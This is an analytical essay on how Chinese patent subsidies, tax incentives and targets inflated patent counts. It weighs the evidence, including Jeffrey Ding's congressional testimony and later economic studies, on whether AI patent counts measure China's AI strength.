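# Chinese patent subsidies and the use of AI patent counts to measure national AI strength

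## How subsidies and targets inflated China's patent counts

China leads the world in the number of artificial intelligence (AI) patents, and commentators often treat that lead as a measure of its strength in the field. The count is open to doubt because for two decades Chinese governments paid applicants to file patents and set targets for the number of patents. In 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cited the resulting inflation as one of several reasons not to infer a lead in AI from a lead in patents and papers. An inflated count does not show that China is weak in AI, since a country can have both an inflated count and a strong industry. The subsidies and the main studies of them covered all fields of technology, so the studies' estimates are for Chinese patents in general, not AI patents in particular.

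### Patents and the signs of their quality

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time in the country that issued it, in exchange for disclosing the invention to the public. China issues three kinds. Invention patents cover new technical solutions and must pass a substantive examination of whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Utility models, which cover small technical improvements, and design patents, which cover appearance, don't have to pass that examination. A headline figure for "Chinese patents" may include all three.

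An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is a patent that the office has issued. An applicant for an invention patent has three years after filing to request an examination. Some never request one, and others do but fail. In the 2000s, only about half of all applications led to a grant, on average 3.87 years after filing, according to *Patent statistics*, Dang and Motohashi's study of Chinese firms under the subsidy programmes.

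Patents vary enormously in value, and because owners seldom sell them, researchers have to estimate their value from indirect signs. One is the forward citation, a reference to the patent in a later patent or paper, which suggests that other inventors found it useful. But citations take years to accumulate, and some come from the owner's own later patents. *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data*, an essay on the Chinese intellectual property law blog China IPR, also cautions that a highly valuable patent may attract very few citations.

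Foreign filings are a more selective measure because an application abroad costs more, must meet a second patent office's requirements, and depends less on domestic subsidies. Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention applications in the United States in 2023, about 3 percent of the number filed in China. But the decision to file abroad also depends on where a company hopes to sell, so foreign figures may miss good inventions meant for the Chinese market. Foreign filings are also open to abuse. By 2025 the US patent office had identified more than 3,900 applications with falsified signatures and related irregularities, although China IPR notes that such cases are a small fraction of filings from China.

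Renewal is a sign of a patent's value to its owner because it costs money. The owner of a Chinese invention patent pays a yearly fee that rises to 8,000 yuan in the last years of the patent's term, and an owner who keeps paying presumably expects something in return. The measure is slow, though, because nobody can yet know how long recent patents will be kept in force.

Finally, patents differ in the breadth of their claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. Each additional term usually adds a restriction, so longer claims tend to protect less and are easier for competitors to design around. Word count is a crude measure of breadth, partly because lawyers draft claims on processes differently from claims on devices.

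### Refunds, rewards, tax status and targets

Shanghai began to subsidise patenting in 1999, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization and the central government worried about the technological competitiveness of domestic firms. Beijing, Tianjin, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Chongqing followed within a year. Lin, Wu and Wu (2021) collected 94 policy documents for *Could government lead the way?* and found that 30 provincial-level governments had a programme by the end of 2007. Central guidelines did not set amounts or methods, so the terms differed widely.

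The simplest subsidy was a refund of official fees. In 2008, by Dang and Motohashi's count, 25 of the 31 mainland provinces refunded some or all of the filing fee, and 16 did the same for the examination fee. Where a province paid at the filing or examination stage, applicants kept the money even if examiners later rejected the application. Eighteen provinces paid a reward when a patent was granted, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. Zhejiang and Hunan switched from refunds to rewards for granted patents.

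The example below is a patent application filed from Tibet for an invention that nobody will ever use. The province refunded both fees in full. The costs are Dang and Motohashi's figures for a typical invention patent.

| Item | Applicant pays (yuan) | Province pays (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | 950 | 950 |
| Patent attorney | about 3,000 | 0 |
| Examination fee | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Registration and first renewal | about 1,455 | 0 |
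| Reward on grant | 0 | 15,000 |
| Total | about 7,905 | 18,450 |

If the office grants the patent, the applicant makes a profit of roughly 10,500 yuan and can let the patent lapse. If the office refuses it, the applicant loses only the attorney's fee of 3,000 yuan. On these figures, applying is profitable on average if the chance of a grant is above about 22 percent, and the actual chance was closer to 50 percent.

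Tibet's subsidies were the most generous. In Hebei, which refunded only part of the filing fee, the same patent would have cost its owner at least 6,400 yuan after subsidies. After 2006, Fujian refunded both fees and paid 2,000 yuan or more on grant, so an applicant who didn't use an attorney could make a small profit. In most of the country, then, direct payments made a worthless patent cheap but not profitable in itself. The low cost mattered a great deal if the patent was useful for some other purpose.

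The most lucrative of these purposes was qualifying for a tax cut. InnoCom, China's largest subsidy programme for industrial innovation, cuts a firm's corporate income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for three years. *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a reform of January 2008 tied this benefit to patents. Local officials score each applicant out of 100, and the firm needs 70 points. Up to 30 points depend on its patents and other registered intellectual property, such as software copyrights, so a firm with no points for intellectual property would need full marks everywhere else. One invention patent, or six utility models or designs, earns the top grade in that category, and anything beyond this adds nothing. The patents must have been granted within the previous three years, but those bought from others count the same as the firm's own inventions. In the large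 city that Wei and colleagues studied, the tax cut was worth about 620,000 yuan per firm per year, far more than the cost of a few extra utility models.

Officials also wanted higher patent counts because they had targets to meet. Prud'homme, in *China's Government-Set Patent Targets and Performance Indicators*, counted more than 10 patent targets at the central level and more than 150 in provincial and municipal documents, most of them due by 2015. Managing IP's *Why patenting targets won't help China innovate* reported a national goal of more than 2 million applications a year by 2015, up from 1.6 million in 2011. Prud'homme objected that the targets relied heavily on a few quantities, such as applications and grants, and that some had no quality criteria.

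Universities faced similar pressure. A patent could help an academic win promotion or research funding, raise the institution's ranking, and in some cases count towards a graduate degree, even if nobody ever licensed it or built the product.

### Effects on counts and quality

Rising totals alone do not reveal how much the incentives added, because Chinese firms were also spending more on research in the same years. To separate the two, Dang and Motohashi matched patent records to the government's annual survey of industrial firms. They took 1,419 firms that reported research spending and had filed at least one invention patent between 1999 and 2008, and estimated what economists call a patent production function. In simplified form it is:

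log(patents) = α · log(research spending in the previous year) + β · (subsidies) + controls

The controls include the firm's size, ownership and industry. The estimated equation can predict how many patents a firm would have produced had β been zero. A late draft of the paper estimates that subsidies raised a typical firm's applications in 2008 by 23 percent and its grants by 26 percent. The published version, *Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015), puts both increases at more than 30 percent. The estimate is imprecise because the draft's simulation used only 86 firms with ten full years of data. It may also be too low because firms that report research spending tend to be large.

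The increase in grants is the more surprising finding, because one would expect examiners to reject the weak applications that subsidies attract. It suggests that counting grants instead of applications does not remove the inflation. An earlier version of the same research, Dang and Motohashi (2013), had concluded that grants were little distorted, but that conclusion did not hold once data on research spending were added.

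Part of the explanation is how applicants responded to different payments. In a larger sample of about 60,000 applications, which excluded the 12 biggest filers, Dang and Motohashi found that refunds of the filing fee lowered the chance that an application would be granted. Applicants filed weaker inventions, then abandoned the applications or had them rejected at examination. Rewards paid on grant raised the chance of success, but the claims were narrower, which made them easier to get past an examiner and less valuable afterwards. The examination fee makes applicants reconsider whether an invention is worth pursuing, and refunds removed that useful filter.

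The evidence that patent claims became narrower is weaker than the rest. Among industrial firms the effect is barely statistically significant, and it is clearest for foreign-funded companies. It is stronger in the 2013 version, which covers some 580,000 applications and includes universities and individuals. That makes sense, because applicants with no product to protect lose little by narrowing a claim. Patents in these data still rose with research spending, and firms with more patents tended to earn a higher return on their assets, so the counts carried some information despite being inflated.

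The damage to quality is easier to see for InnoCom. Wei and colleagues followed about 90,000 holders of patents and software copyrights in one city from 2005 to 2012. Before the 2008 reform, owners kept around 80 percent of the patents they had developed themselves in force for at least three years after grant. After the reform, that share fell by about 10 percentage points, and citations also declined. An additional patent was associated with a 4.1 percent rise in a firm's sales per employee before the reform. Afterwards, this association disappeared or, with looser controls for differences between firms, turned slightly negative.

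The stronger evidence comes from comparing firms on either side of the threshold of six, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also reflect other events of 2008, such as the global financial crisis. Firms with fewer than six pieces of intellectual property, which had the most to gain from acquiring more, increased their holdings faster after the reform than firms with six or more. They were also less likely to renew what they acquired. Wei and colleagues found from the officials' score sheets that officials could not judge the quality of patents. Scores rose with the number of patents up to six but were unrelated to later citations or renewals.

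Because purchased patents qualified, firms and inventors who could not claim the tax cut themselves also had an incentive to produce cheap patents and sell them to those who could. The city's patent trade grew by about 40 percent a year before 2008 and 76 percent a year after. Wei and colleagues modelled these decisions and estimated a net loss to society of more than 2 billion yuan a year in that one city, or 59 percent of the subsidy budget. They estimated that patent trading had increased the loss by half. *Mild Government Failure* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the paper, gives a return of minus 19.7 percent, which would have been plus 7.8 percent if officials had been able to tell good patents from bad. The gap between the two versions suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the model, though they may not define the loss in exactly the same way. In both,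 the programme lost money for society and patent trading made the loss worse.

Patent targets also affected when applications were filed. Sun, Lei, Wright and two co-authors examined filings by Chinese applicants in China and the United States for an article in *Nature Biotechnology*, which one of the five summarised in China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021). Applications bunched at the end of the year, when officials and institutions had to meet their targets, and patents filed then received fewer forward citations than those filed in other months. The citation gap widened after 2000, when patenting entered state planning. The gap suggests that applicants drafted hastily or filed inventions they would not otherwise have tried to patent, rather than merely bringing forward applications they would have filed in January.

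Unlike some other researchers, Lin and colleagues conclude that the subsidies improved technological quality, chiefly by encouraging experienced innovators, whom many provinces favoured when awarding them. They compared provinces before and after each introduced its programme, using invention patents from 1995 to 2010 and controlling for research spending and foreign investment. Ten years after a programme began, they estimate, a province had 49 percent more applications, 58 percent more granted patents and 60 percent more citations from later patents than it would have had without one, as well as more claims and inventors. They found no effect on renewals or withdrawals.

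The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the citation figure is a total for the whole province, not an average per patent. A province with 58 percent more patents of the same quality would collect roughly 58 percent more citations, which is very close to what Lin and colleagues report. Read this way, their results are evidence that average quality stayed the same as the number of patents grew. That still counts against the view that subsidies produced only worthless patents. But their estimate of how much patent counts were inflated is larger than Dang and Motohashi's.

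The samples also differ. Dang and Motohashi removed the largest filers because two of them, the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, are based in Guangdong, which launched its subsidies in 2000, just as both companies were becoming prolific inventors for other reasons. The provincial totals include them, so some of their success may show up as an effect of the subsidy. Lin and colleagues also argue that applicants could not have profited from the programmes, which refunded only part of the costs. The reward in Tibet is a counterexample, and a refund can attract a weak application without yielding a profit. Their data also end in 2010, too early to capture much of InnoCom's effect.

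### The reversal of 2021

On 27 January 2021, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the country's patent office, decided to end subsidies for patent applications. According to China IPR, Sun and colleagues saw this decision as implicit recognition of the problems with planned targets. Subsidies for granted patents were to be phased out by 2025. CNIPA also stepped up action against what it calls "abnormal" filings, which are applications made for some purpose other than protecting a real invention, such as collecting a subsidy.

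The order covers only direct payments, which were one incentive among several. Local tax and science offices, rather than CNIPA, run InnoCom, and universities can reward staff for patents without a provincial subsidy. An invention patent can also remain in force for 20 years, so one filed in 2020 to collect a reward could still appear in China's total of patents in force in 2040 if its owner keeps paying the renewal fees. Cumulative counts of all patents ever filed or granted will permanently include those from the subsidised years, whether or not their owners renew them.

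## Jeffrey Ding's case against reading AI strength from patent and paper counts

Ding testified on 7 June 2019, about a year and a half before CNIPA turned against subsidies for patent applications. He was then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, where he led work on China at the Center for the Governance of AI and wrote ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. He was responding to the popular view that China was an AI superpower about to overtake the United States, and he cited *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, as an example.

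### The 2019 testimony

Ding first objected that people used "AI" for everything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, so a claim that a country led in AI had no definite meaning. He pointed to a 2018 congressional white paper in which the only evidence for a warning about China's growing investment in AI was the country's research spending in all fields. To avoid this vagueness, he broke national capability down in three ways: by research inputs and outputs, by layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and by subfields such as computer vision. Patents and papers are research outputs, so they are only part of the first breakdown.

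Ding accepted that China led in raw numbers. He cited WIPO (2019), a survey of AI patents by the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which found that China's patent office had received the most first filings in AI since 2014. Chinese AI papers had outnumbered American ones since 2006. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, a yearly collection of data on the field, put China's share of the world's AI papers at 25 percent by 2017 and the American share at 17 percent (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018). But China's lead in patents depended on how they were counted, since the same report listed the United States, South Korea and Japan as the three largest producers of AI patents in 2014.

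Ding objected that raw counts did not measure quality. The table gives the main comparisons from his written statement in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing record, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). The figures date from that time and do not describe either country today.

| Measure | China | United States | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in highly cited AI patent families | 5th | 1st | 2019 report |
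| AI applications later filed in another country | 4% | 32% | 2019 report |
| Citations of AI papers, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above | 2016 |
| Share of world funding for AI startups | 48% | 38% | 2017 |
| Share of open-source AI software mainly developed there | 13% | 66% | 2018 report |
| Facial-recognition patents | 900 | under 150 | 2017 |
| Military patents on autonomous or unmanned systems | under 100 | over 700 | 2003–2015 |

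A patent family is all the filings, in any country, that cover one invention. China's fifth place in highly cited families is weaker evidence of low patent quality than it looks, because citations take years to build up and most of China's AI patents were new. WIPO found that half of all AI patents had appeared in the previous five years. A country that took the lead only in 2014 would probably have ranked low in 2019 even if its patents were as good as other countries'.

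The foreign filing figures have less of this problem, since an applicant must decide fairly early whether to file abroad. Japan's share was higher still, at 40 percent. At the Chinese and American rates, China would have needed eight times as many first filings as the United States to end up with the same number of inventions filed abroad. The share filed abroad is the strongest of Ding's patent figures, though it leaves out inventions meant only for the Chinese market.

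Subsidies play a very small part in Ding's argument. He mentions them in one sentence of his written statement, citing an estimate that they inflated China's patent counts by "more than 20 percent". He left them out of his spoken statement and did not mention patent targets at all. His other figures don't depend on subsidies either. If subsidies had raised Chinese filings by 30 percent and none of the extra applications had been filed abroad, the share filed abroad without those applications would have been about 5 percent instead of 4, still far below 32. Subsidies of that size would therefore explain little of the gap.

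The estimate comes from Dang and Motohashi. Ding cited their published article, but its abstract gives a higher figure of more than 30 percent. His number matches the abstract of their late draft, which is free online, so he probably took it from there and slightly understated his case. The draft also mentions Li (2012), who used provincial data and found that subsidies raised applications by 60 percent.

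The choice between 20 and 30 percent doesn't matter much. Applications by Chinese inventors grew by about 30 percent a year from 1999 to 2009, so inflation of that size equals roughly one year's growth. The estimate is also for 2008, so it doesn't necessarily apply to AI patents filed a decade later. Ding's sentence omits Dang and Motohashi's conclusion that patent counts were still a useful measure of innovation in China if researchers adjusted them for the subsidies.

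Ding's figures on papers use field-weighted citation impact, which here is the average number of citations received by a region's AI authors divided by the average for all AI authors. A score of 1 is the world average, and the American score was 1.83. His figure for China, 15 percent below the world average, is harder to trace. Shoham and colleagues mention a score of 0.85 only as an example of how to read the scale, and they plot China's actual score on a chart without giving the number. Ding may have read the value off the chart or mistaken the example for a result.

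A year later, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* put the citation impact of American papers about 50 percent above that of Chinese papers, whereas Ding's figures imply that it was more than double. The American score had fallen to 40 percent above the world average, which would put China only about 7 percent below the average. Citation habits don't change that much in a year, so part of the difference probably comes from a change in data or method. The United States led in both editions, but the size of its lead was uncertain. China was also catching up, since its authors received 44 percent more citations in 2016 than in 2000, relative to the world average.

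Averages have a further weakness, which the Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* pointed out about a similar set of figures. A country's average can rise because it publishes more middling papers or fewer bad ones, without any change in its best papers. Many weak papers can also pull down the average of a country that produces plenty of excellent ones, which matter most for a claim about leadership.

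Ding relied on other evidence for his larger claim that China was not about to overtake the United States. Twelve of the 20 companies that spent the most on research in software and computer services were American, and three were Chinese. One survey placed 41 percent of the world's AI experts in the United States and 2 percent in China, although China came second in the number of people who could apply existing AI tools. American companies also controlled most of the open-source software that developers everywhere used to build their systems. The spending figures have a milder form of the fault that Ding found in the congressional white paper, because they cover all of each company's research, not just AI. The evidence on software and talent is more direct, and it would still be valid even if patent counts were perfectly accurate.

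### Where Ding relied on patent counts himself

In the same statement, Ding cited China's 900 facial-recognition patents as a sign that it had pulled ahead in that subfield, though he had just warned against raw counts of this kind. If subsidies had inflated the count by 30 percent, China would still have about 690 patents, more than four times the American number. But Ding's other test was whether patents were also filed abroad. If the rates he gave for AI as a whole held for facial recognition, about 36 Chinese patents and up to 48 American ones would pass, and China's lead would disappear.

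Those rates may not hold for facial recognition, and Ding had other reasons for thinking China was strong in that field. Many of the patents belonged to successful startups such as SenseTime and Megvii, and he told the commissioners that state surveillance and the sharing of police data with companies had helped the industry. His position is consistent if he uses the patents only to support a conclusion that other evidence already suggests. But someone who claims that China leads in AI more broadly could use patents the same way, and the two sides would then have to argue about the other evidence.

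The American lead in military patents is also based on a raw count, taken from a dissertation by Jon Schmid, who searched the abstracts of military patents for the words "autonomous" and "unmanned". Commissioner James Talent asked whether it conflicted with the testimony of another witness, Elsa Kania, who had described rapid Chinese progress in military AI. Kania replied that military research was more secret than civilian research, especially in China, and so appeared less readily in patents and papers. Ding agreed that the measure was imperfect and that many of the most important systems would never be patented, but he defended it because military suppliers do patent the components. Secrecy could still have lowered the Chinese count more than the American one, while subsidies raise the Chinese count. If so, correcting only for subsidy-driven inflation would make a military comparison less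 accurate.

Commissioner Roy Kamphausen challenged Ding most directly on patents. He said he wanted to be persuaded, but asked Ding to answer the charge that his points about patent quality were "special pleading" on behalf of the West, and to say how Chinese scholars responded to them. Ding replied that much of his evidence came from Chinese sources, such as a government white paper with figures on open-source software, and that Chinese analysts tended to play down their country's advantages.

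That is a reasonable defence of his general picture, but what Chinese officials think of Chinese software doesn't show whether patent citations and foreign filings are fair tests of Chinese inventions. The white paper's contributors also included Baidu, Huawei and Peking University, and they called open-source software an area China had to fight for. Organisations that stand to gain from government support have a reason to stress how far behind their country is.

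In response to Kamphausen's question, Ding also gave reasons to doubt his own view. He said that new kinds of AI chip might give latecomers an opening, and suggested that he and others might be paying too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. The United States might go on inventing more while China put the inventions to use faster. He still thought the United States would keep its lead, partly because he expected it to spread the technology more sustainably, taking care to prevent accidents that damage trust.

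### The 2023 argument about diffusion

Ding, by then an assistant professor at George Washington University, appeared before the Commission a second time on 24 February 2023. He spoke mainly about diffusion, developing his earlier view that the United States would have the advantage in it. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) distinguished innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new technology, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread technology through its economy. He argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

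In 2019, Ding had argued that patent counts measured innovation badly. Now he argued that even a good measure of innovation could mislead, because a country grows richer from a technology only when its businesses use it, wherever it was invented. He cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cited research by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, in which measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting rates did. If he is right, China's patent count would be a poor guide to its economic future even with every subsidised patent removed.

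Ding measured the deficit using WIPO's 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's rank within each group, so a lower average is better. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group included links between businesses and universities.

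| Average rank, 2020 | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 |

China ranked almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, but China's drop was more than twice as large. The result depends on how Ding grouped the indicators, and some could go in either group. Links between businesses and universities, for instance, help to produce inventions as well as to spread them. Averaging ranks also hides how far apart countries are, since a gap of ten places may be large or trivial in practice.

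Ding's evidence from information technology was more direct than the first index because it concerned use itself. China had deployed mobile payments and high-speed rail on a huge scale, but its businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. On an index of access to and use of information technology compiled by the International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. But the ranking came from a 2017 report, and Chinese technology can change a lot in six years.

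Ding cited the Soviet Union as a historical precedent. He argued that analysts after the Second World War overestimated Soviet technology as a whole because they looked at innovation and missed how poorly new technology spread through the economy. He had made a similar point in 2019, when Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Ding replied that its launch in 1957 might have led Americans to overrate Soviet capabilities.

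The Soviet comparison shows that a diffusion deficit can mislead observers, but it doesn't show that China's deficit is as serious as the Soviet Union's was. Ding listed trade openness among the things that help a country adopt technology, and China trades with the rest of the world far more than the Soviet Union did. He also acknowledged that latecomers sometimes adopt new technology faster than the countries that pioneered it. At the 2019 hearing, Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler recalled that the US government had underestimated how quickly China could modernise its military. Kania added that when she began studying Chinese military innovation, most specialists were deeply sceptical that China could innovate at all.

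In a 2020 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt took a more favourable view of China's ability to spread AI than Ding did. Ding thought they gave too much weight to its number of computer science graduates. To measure quality, he counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities met this standard, compared with 29 Chinese ones. He added that papers written jointly by academics and company researchers, a sign that ideas move between universities and industry, were more than twice as common in the United States as in China from 2015 to 2019.

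The joint papers are directly relevant to diffusion, but the university test is less convincing. Ding argues that spreading a technology depends on large numbers of competent engineers, and a university could train them well without employing anyone who publishes at a top conference. The test shows that American research talent was spread across more institutions, which probably helps, but it does not measure the skill of ordinary graduates.

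By early 2023, reports that China had overtaken the United States in elite AI research were becoming common. Ding also objected to these, because they tended to rely on journals. AI moves quickly, and researchers often publish their best work at conferences, where the United States had produced more papers, and more heavily cited ones, throughout the previous decade. This is a sound reason to distrust a ranking based on journals alone, but at least one major conference already had nearly equal numbers of papers from the two countries. Shoham and colleagues counted 268 accepted papers from the United States and 265 from China at the 2018 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. China's submissions were weaker on average, with 21 percent accepted against 29 percent of the American ones, but China submitted more.

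Ding limited his argument about diffusion to whether a rising power can use new technology to grow faster than its rivals over the long run. He noted that innovation and diffusion go together in many countries, so the distinction matters only where they diverge. He also thought it too early to judge China's recent investments in AI education, including an undergraduate major the government approved in 2018. According to George Washington University's Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, he later made the same argument to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and applied it to national security as well as economic competition.

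Ding's argument is hardest to apply to national security. He told the Commission that it had less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power, for which it may be right to look at innovation first. An army also needs to spread a new system through its ranks, and he pointed out that some are slow to do so. But a government can use a few advanced weapons or surveillance systems without waiting for thousands of small businesses to adopt cloud computing.

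## The case that Chinese AI patents reflect real invention

Ding's 2019 figures predate the surge in Chinese AI patents. Economists have since tested whether recent Chinese patents contain real technical work, and most of their results count against dismissing them. These results are compatible with subsidies having swelled the counts, because a company can collect a subsidy for an invention it would have made anyway. But if most Chinese patents existed only to earn public money, investors would have little reason to value them, other inventors would have little reason to cite them, and their text would mostly repeat earlier patents.

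### Which patents count as AI

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, give the most direct evidence on AI. Neither country's patent office has an official AI category, so they first had to decide which patents to count. The US office had published a dataset built with a machine-learning model, but only 40.5 percent of the patents the model flagged were about AI, and the model identified only 37.5 percent of all AI patents.

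Fang and colleagues took a language model trained on patent text and trained it further on patents that people had labelled as AI or not. They built a separate classifier for each of seven AI subfields, such as speech and computer vision, and counted a patent as AI if it belonged to at least one of them. On labelled patents held back from training, 97 percent of the patents the classifiers flagged were about AI (precision), and the classifiers found 91 percent of the AI patents (recall).

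Those scores come from American patents only. For China, Fang and colleagues ran the classifiers on English versions of the abstracts and claims and checked the results indirectly. The Chinese patents flagged as AI cited American AI patents far more heavily than other Chinese patents did, and they used similar vocabulary. This suggests that the classifiers identify the right subject, but the checks can't distinguish a worthless patent about neural networks from a good one. The category is also broad. One of the paper's examples is a controller that adjusts the cooling of a computer chip, and about a fifth of the patents each country granted in 2023 qualified as AI.

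### What the patents are worth to investors

To estimate the value of a patent, Fang and colleagues used a method that Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, developed for American companies. When an office grants a patent, the owner's share price may move. The method takes the part of the movement that the wider market doesn't explain and converts it into money. In outline:

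value per patent = (unexplained return × company's market value) ÷ number of patents granted to it that day

Suppose a company worth 50 billion yuan receives ten patents, and its shares beat the market by 0.02 percent. The gain is 10 million yuan, so each patent is worth 1 million yuan. The full method also corrects for random price movements and for investors having partly expected the grants.

By this measure, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both countries and in every subfield. The American premium was largest in machine learning, planning and natural language processing (software that handles human language). The Chinese premium was largest in natural language processing, knowledge processing and computer vision. The paper charts the premiums but doesn't state their size. Fang and colleagues argue that the premiums are hard to reconcile with the view that companies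 patent mainly for subsidies.

Direct subsidy payments are small for a listed company, and patents beyond the number needed for the InnoCom tax cut bring no further tax benefit, so subsidies are probably not the main reason investors welcome a patent.

The way the method calculates value is a bigger problem. The estimate rises with the company's market value, and all the patents a company receives on one day get the same value. AI patents could therefore look more valuable because larger companies own more of them. The method also assumes that no patent has a negative value, so a positive figure for Chinese AI patents is informative only when compared with the figure for other patents.

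The valuation covers only listed companies, so it also leaves out most of the leading patent owners. Of the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents in the paper's ranking, five are universities, and neither Huawei nor the power company State Grid is itself listed. Fang and colleagues extend the premium to "non-market actors" in their conclusion, but universities have no share prices that could support this claim.

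The premium also doesn't show that Chinese AI patents are on par with American ones. It compares them with other Chinese patents, and subsidies may have lowered the average quality of those. Chinese patents were worth less on average than American ones, but Fang and colleagues attribute this to the different sizes of the two markets, so it doesn't show that the Chinese inventions were worse.

### Who cites Chinese patents

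Universities have no share price, so Fang and colleagues looked at how often private Chinese firms cite patents held by universities and by state-owned firms. For each type of owner, they divided its share of the citations by its share of all patents, then scaled the three results to add up to 1.

| Owner of the cited patent | Citations from private firms' AI patents | Citations from their other patents | If ownership made no difference |
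|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 0.467 | 0.506 | 0.333 |
| State-owned firms | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.333 |
| Universities and institutes | 0.212 | 0.207 | 0.333 |

In AI, private firms favour patents from other private firms. Patent for patent, they cite those of state-owned firms about 70 percent as often, and those of universities and institutes about 45 percent as often. Fang and colleagues conclude that private firms are more likely to build on inventions from the state sector than on those of other private firms. That doesn't follow, because they compare the combined score of the two state-sector groups, 0.533, with the 0.467 for private firms alone. If ownership made no difference, the two state-sector groups would together score 0.667.

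These rates are still too high for patents that are mostly junk. But American companies cite patents from research institutions about 90 percent as often as they cite company patents, so Chinese universities compare poorly. One possible reason is that American universities patent much less and may be choosier about what they file.

Citations may also be a weaker measure of a patent's value in China than elsewhere. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Yin and Sun that found no correlation between the citations a Chinese patent received and its initial price at auction. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation doesn't always mean that the later inventor used the earlier work.

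Fang and colleagues also measured how far each country's inventors rely on the other's patents. For China, the calculation is:

(citations to US patents ÷ stock of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ stock of Chinese patents)

A score of 1 would mean that Chinese inventors cite both countries' patents at the same rate, adjusted for the number available to cite. Each country's reliance on the other's patents has grown since 2005, but unevenly. In AI, Chinese inventors cite American patents more intensively than they do in other fields, while American inventors cite Chinese patents less intensively. The imbalance is largest in areas based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

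Americans cite Chinese work at a lower rate in AI than in other fields. A large number of weak Chinese patents would lower the rate in every field, so it cannot explain this difference. The likelier explanation is that more of the influential ideas in AI came from the United States. Chinese AI patents could still reflect real invention, since building on recent American research is technical work.

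*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links patents to papers through shared scientific phrases instead of citations. It finds that China's share of the science underlying critical technologies as a group exceeded the American share in 2025. However, its main sample contains only journal papers, so it may miss much of the AI research that appears at conferences.

### What the text of patents reveals

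Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, compiled almost 14 million patent publications by domestic Chinese applicants and focused on the 14 technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical, including AI, biotechnology and hypersonics. Using four measures based on patent text, they found that the quality of Chinese patents in these fields had not declined relative to American patents as Chinese patenting grew. Fewer than one in ten of the Chinese patents involved an inventor with American experience or training, so returning engineers don't explain the growth.

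According to conference slides for the project, *Sputnik Moments* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2025), the team began with American patents linked to defence funding and noted their technical classes and the two-word phrases specific to each technology. The team then counted a Chinese or American patent as critical if it belonged to one of those classes and had at least one of the phrases in its title or abstract.

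One measure of patent quality is whether a patent contains phrases associated with disruptive technologies. The share of Chinese critical-technology patents containing such phrases rose from under 2 percent in the early 1990s to 16 percent in 2022, according to Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* (2026). The American share was about 20 percent.

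*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) measures a patent's importance by comparing its wording with that of earlier and later patents. A patent counts as important if its wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, as the first patents on a new kind of engine would if other inventors took it up. One version of the measure ranks each patent only against others from the same country, so it cannot show which country's patents are better. Another allows that comparison by pooling Chinese and American patents within each technology. *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag, 2026) reports that Chinese patents gained textual importance relative to American ones in almost all the critical technologies between 2006 and 2021.

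Skilled drafting could raise some of these scores. A patent attorney can easily put fashionable phrases into an abstract, which would help the patent count as critical and look disruptive. The comparison with later patents is harder to manipulate because it depends on what other people write afterwards. But an applicant who copies a new idea early will also produce a patent that differs from older ones and resembles later ones. If subsidies then lead to many imitations, the imitated patents will seem more influential.

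Counting words also doesn't measure how large a technical step is. Boeing and colleagues give the example of a field that moves to electric vehicles from either automobiles or horse carriages. The keywords change completely in both cases, but the move from horse carriages is a much larger step.

Lerner and colleagues also present evidence that does not depend on wording. Across technologies and years, the number of leading scientific articles accounts for 48 percent of the variation in Chinese patenting, compared with 15 percent in the United States. This suggests that Chinese patents tend to appear where research is strong. However, patents and papers both grew steeply in China, which may explain some of the correlation.

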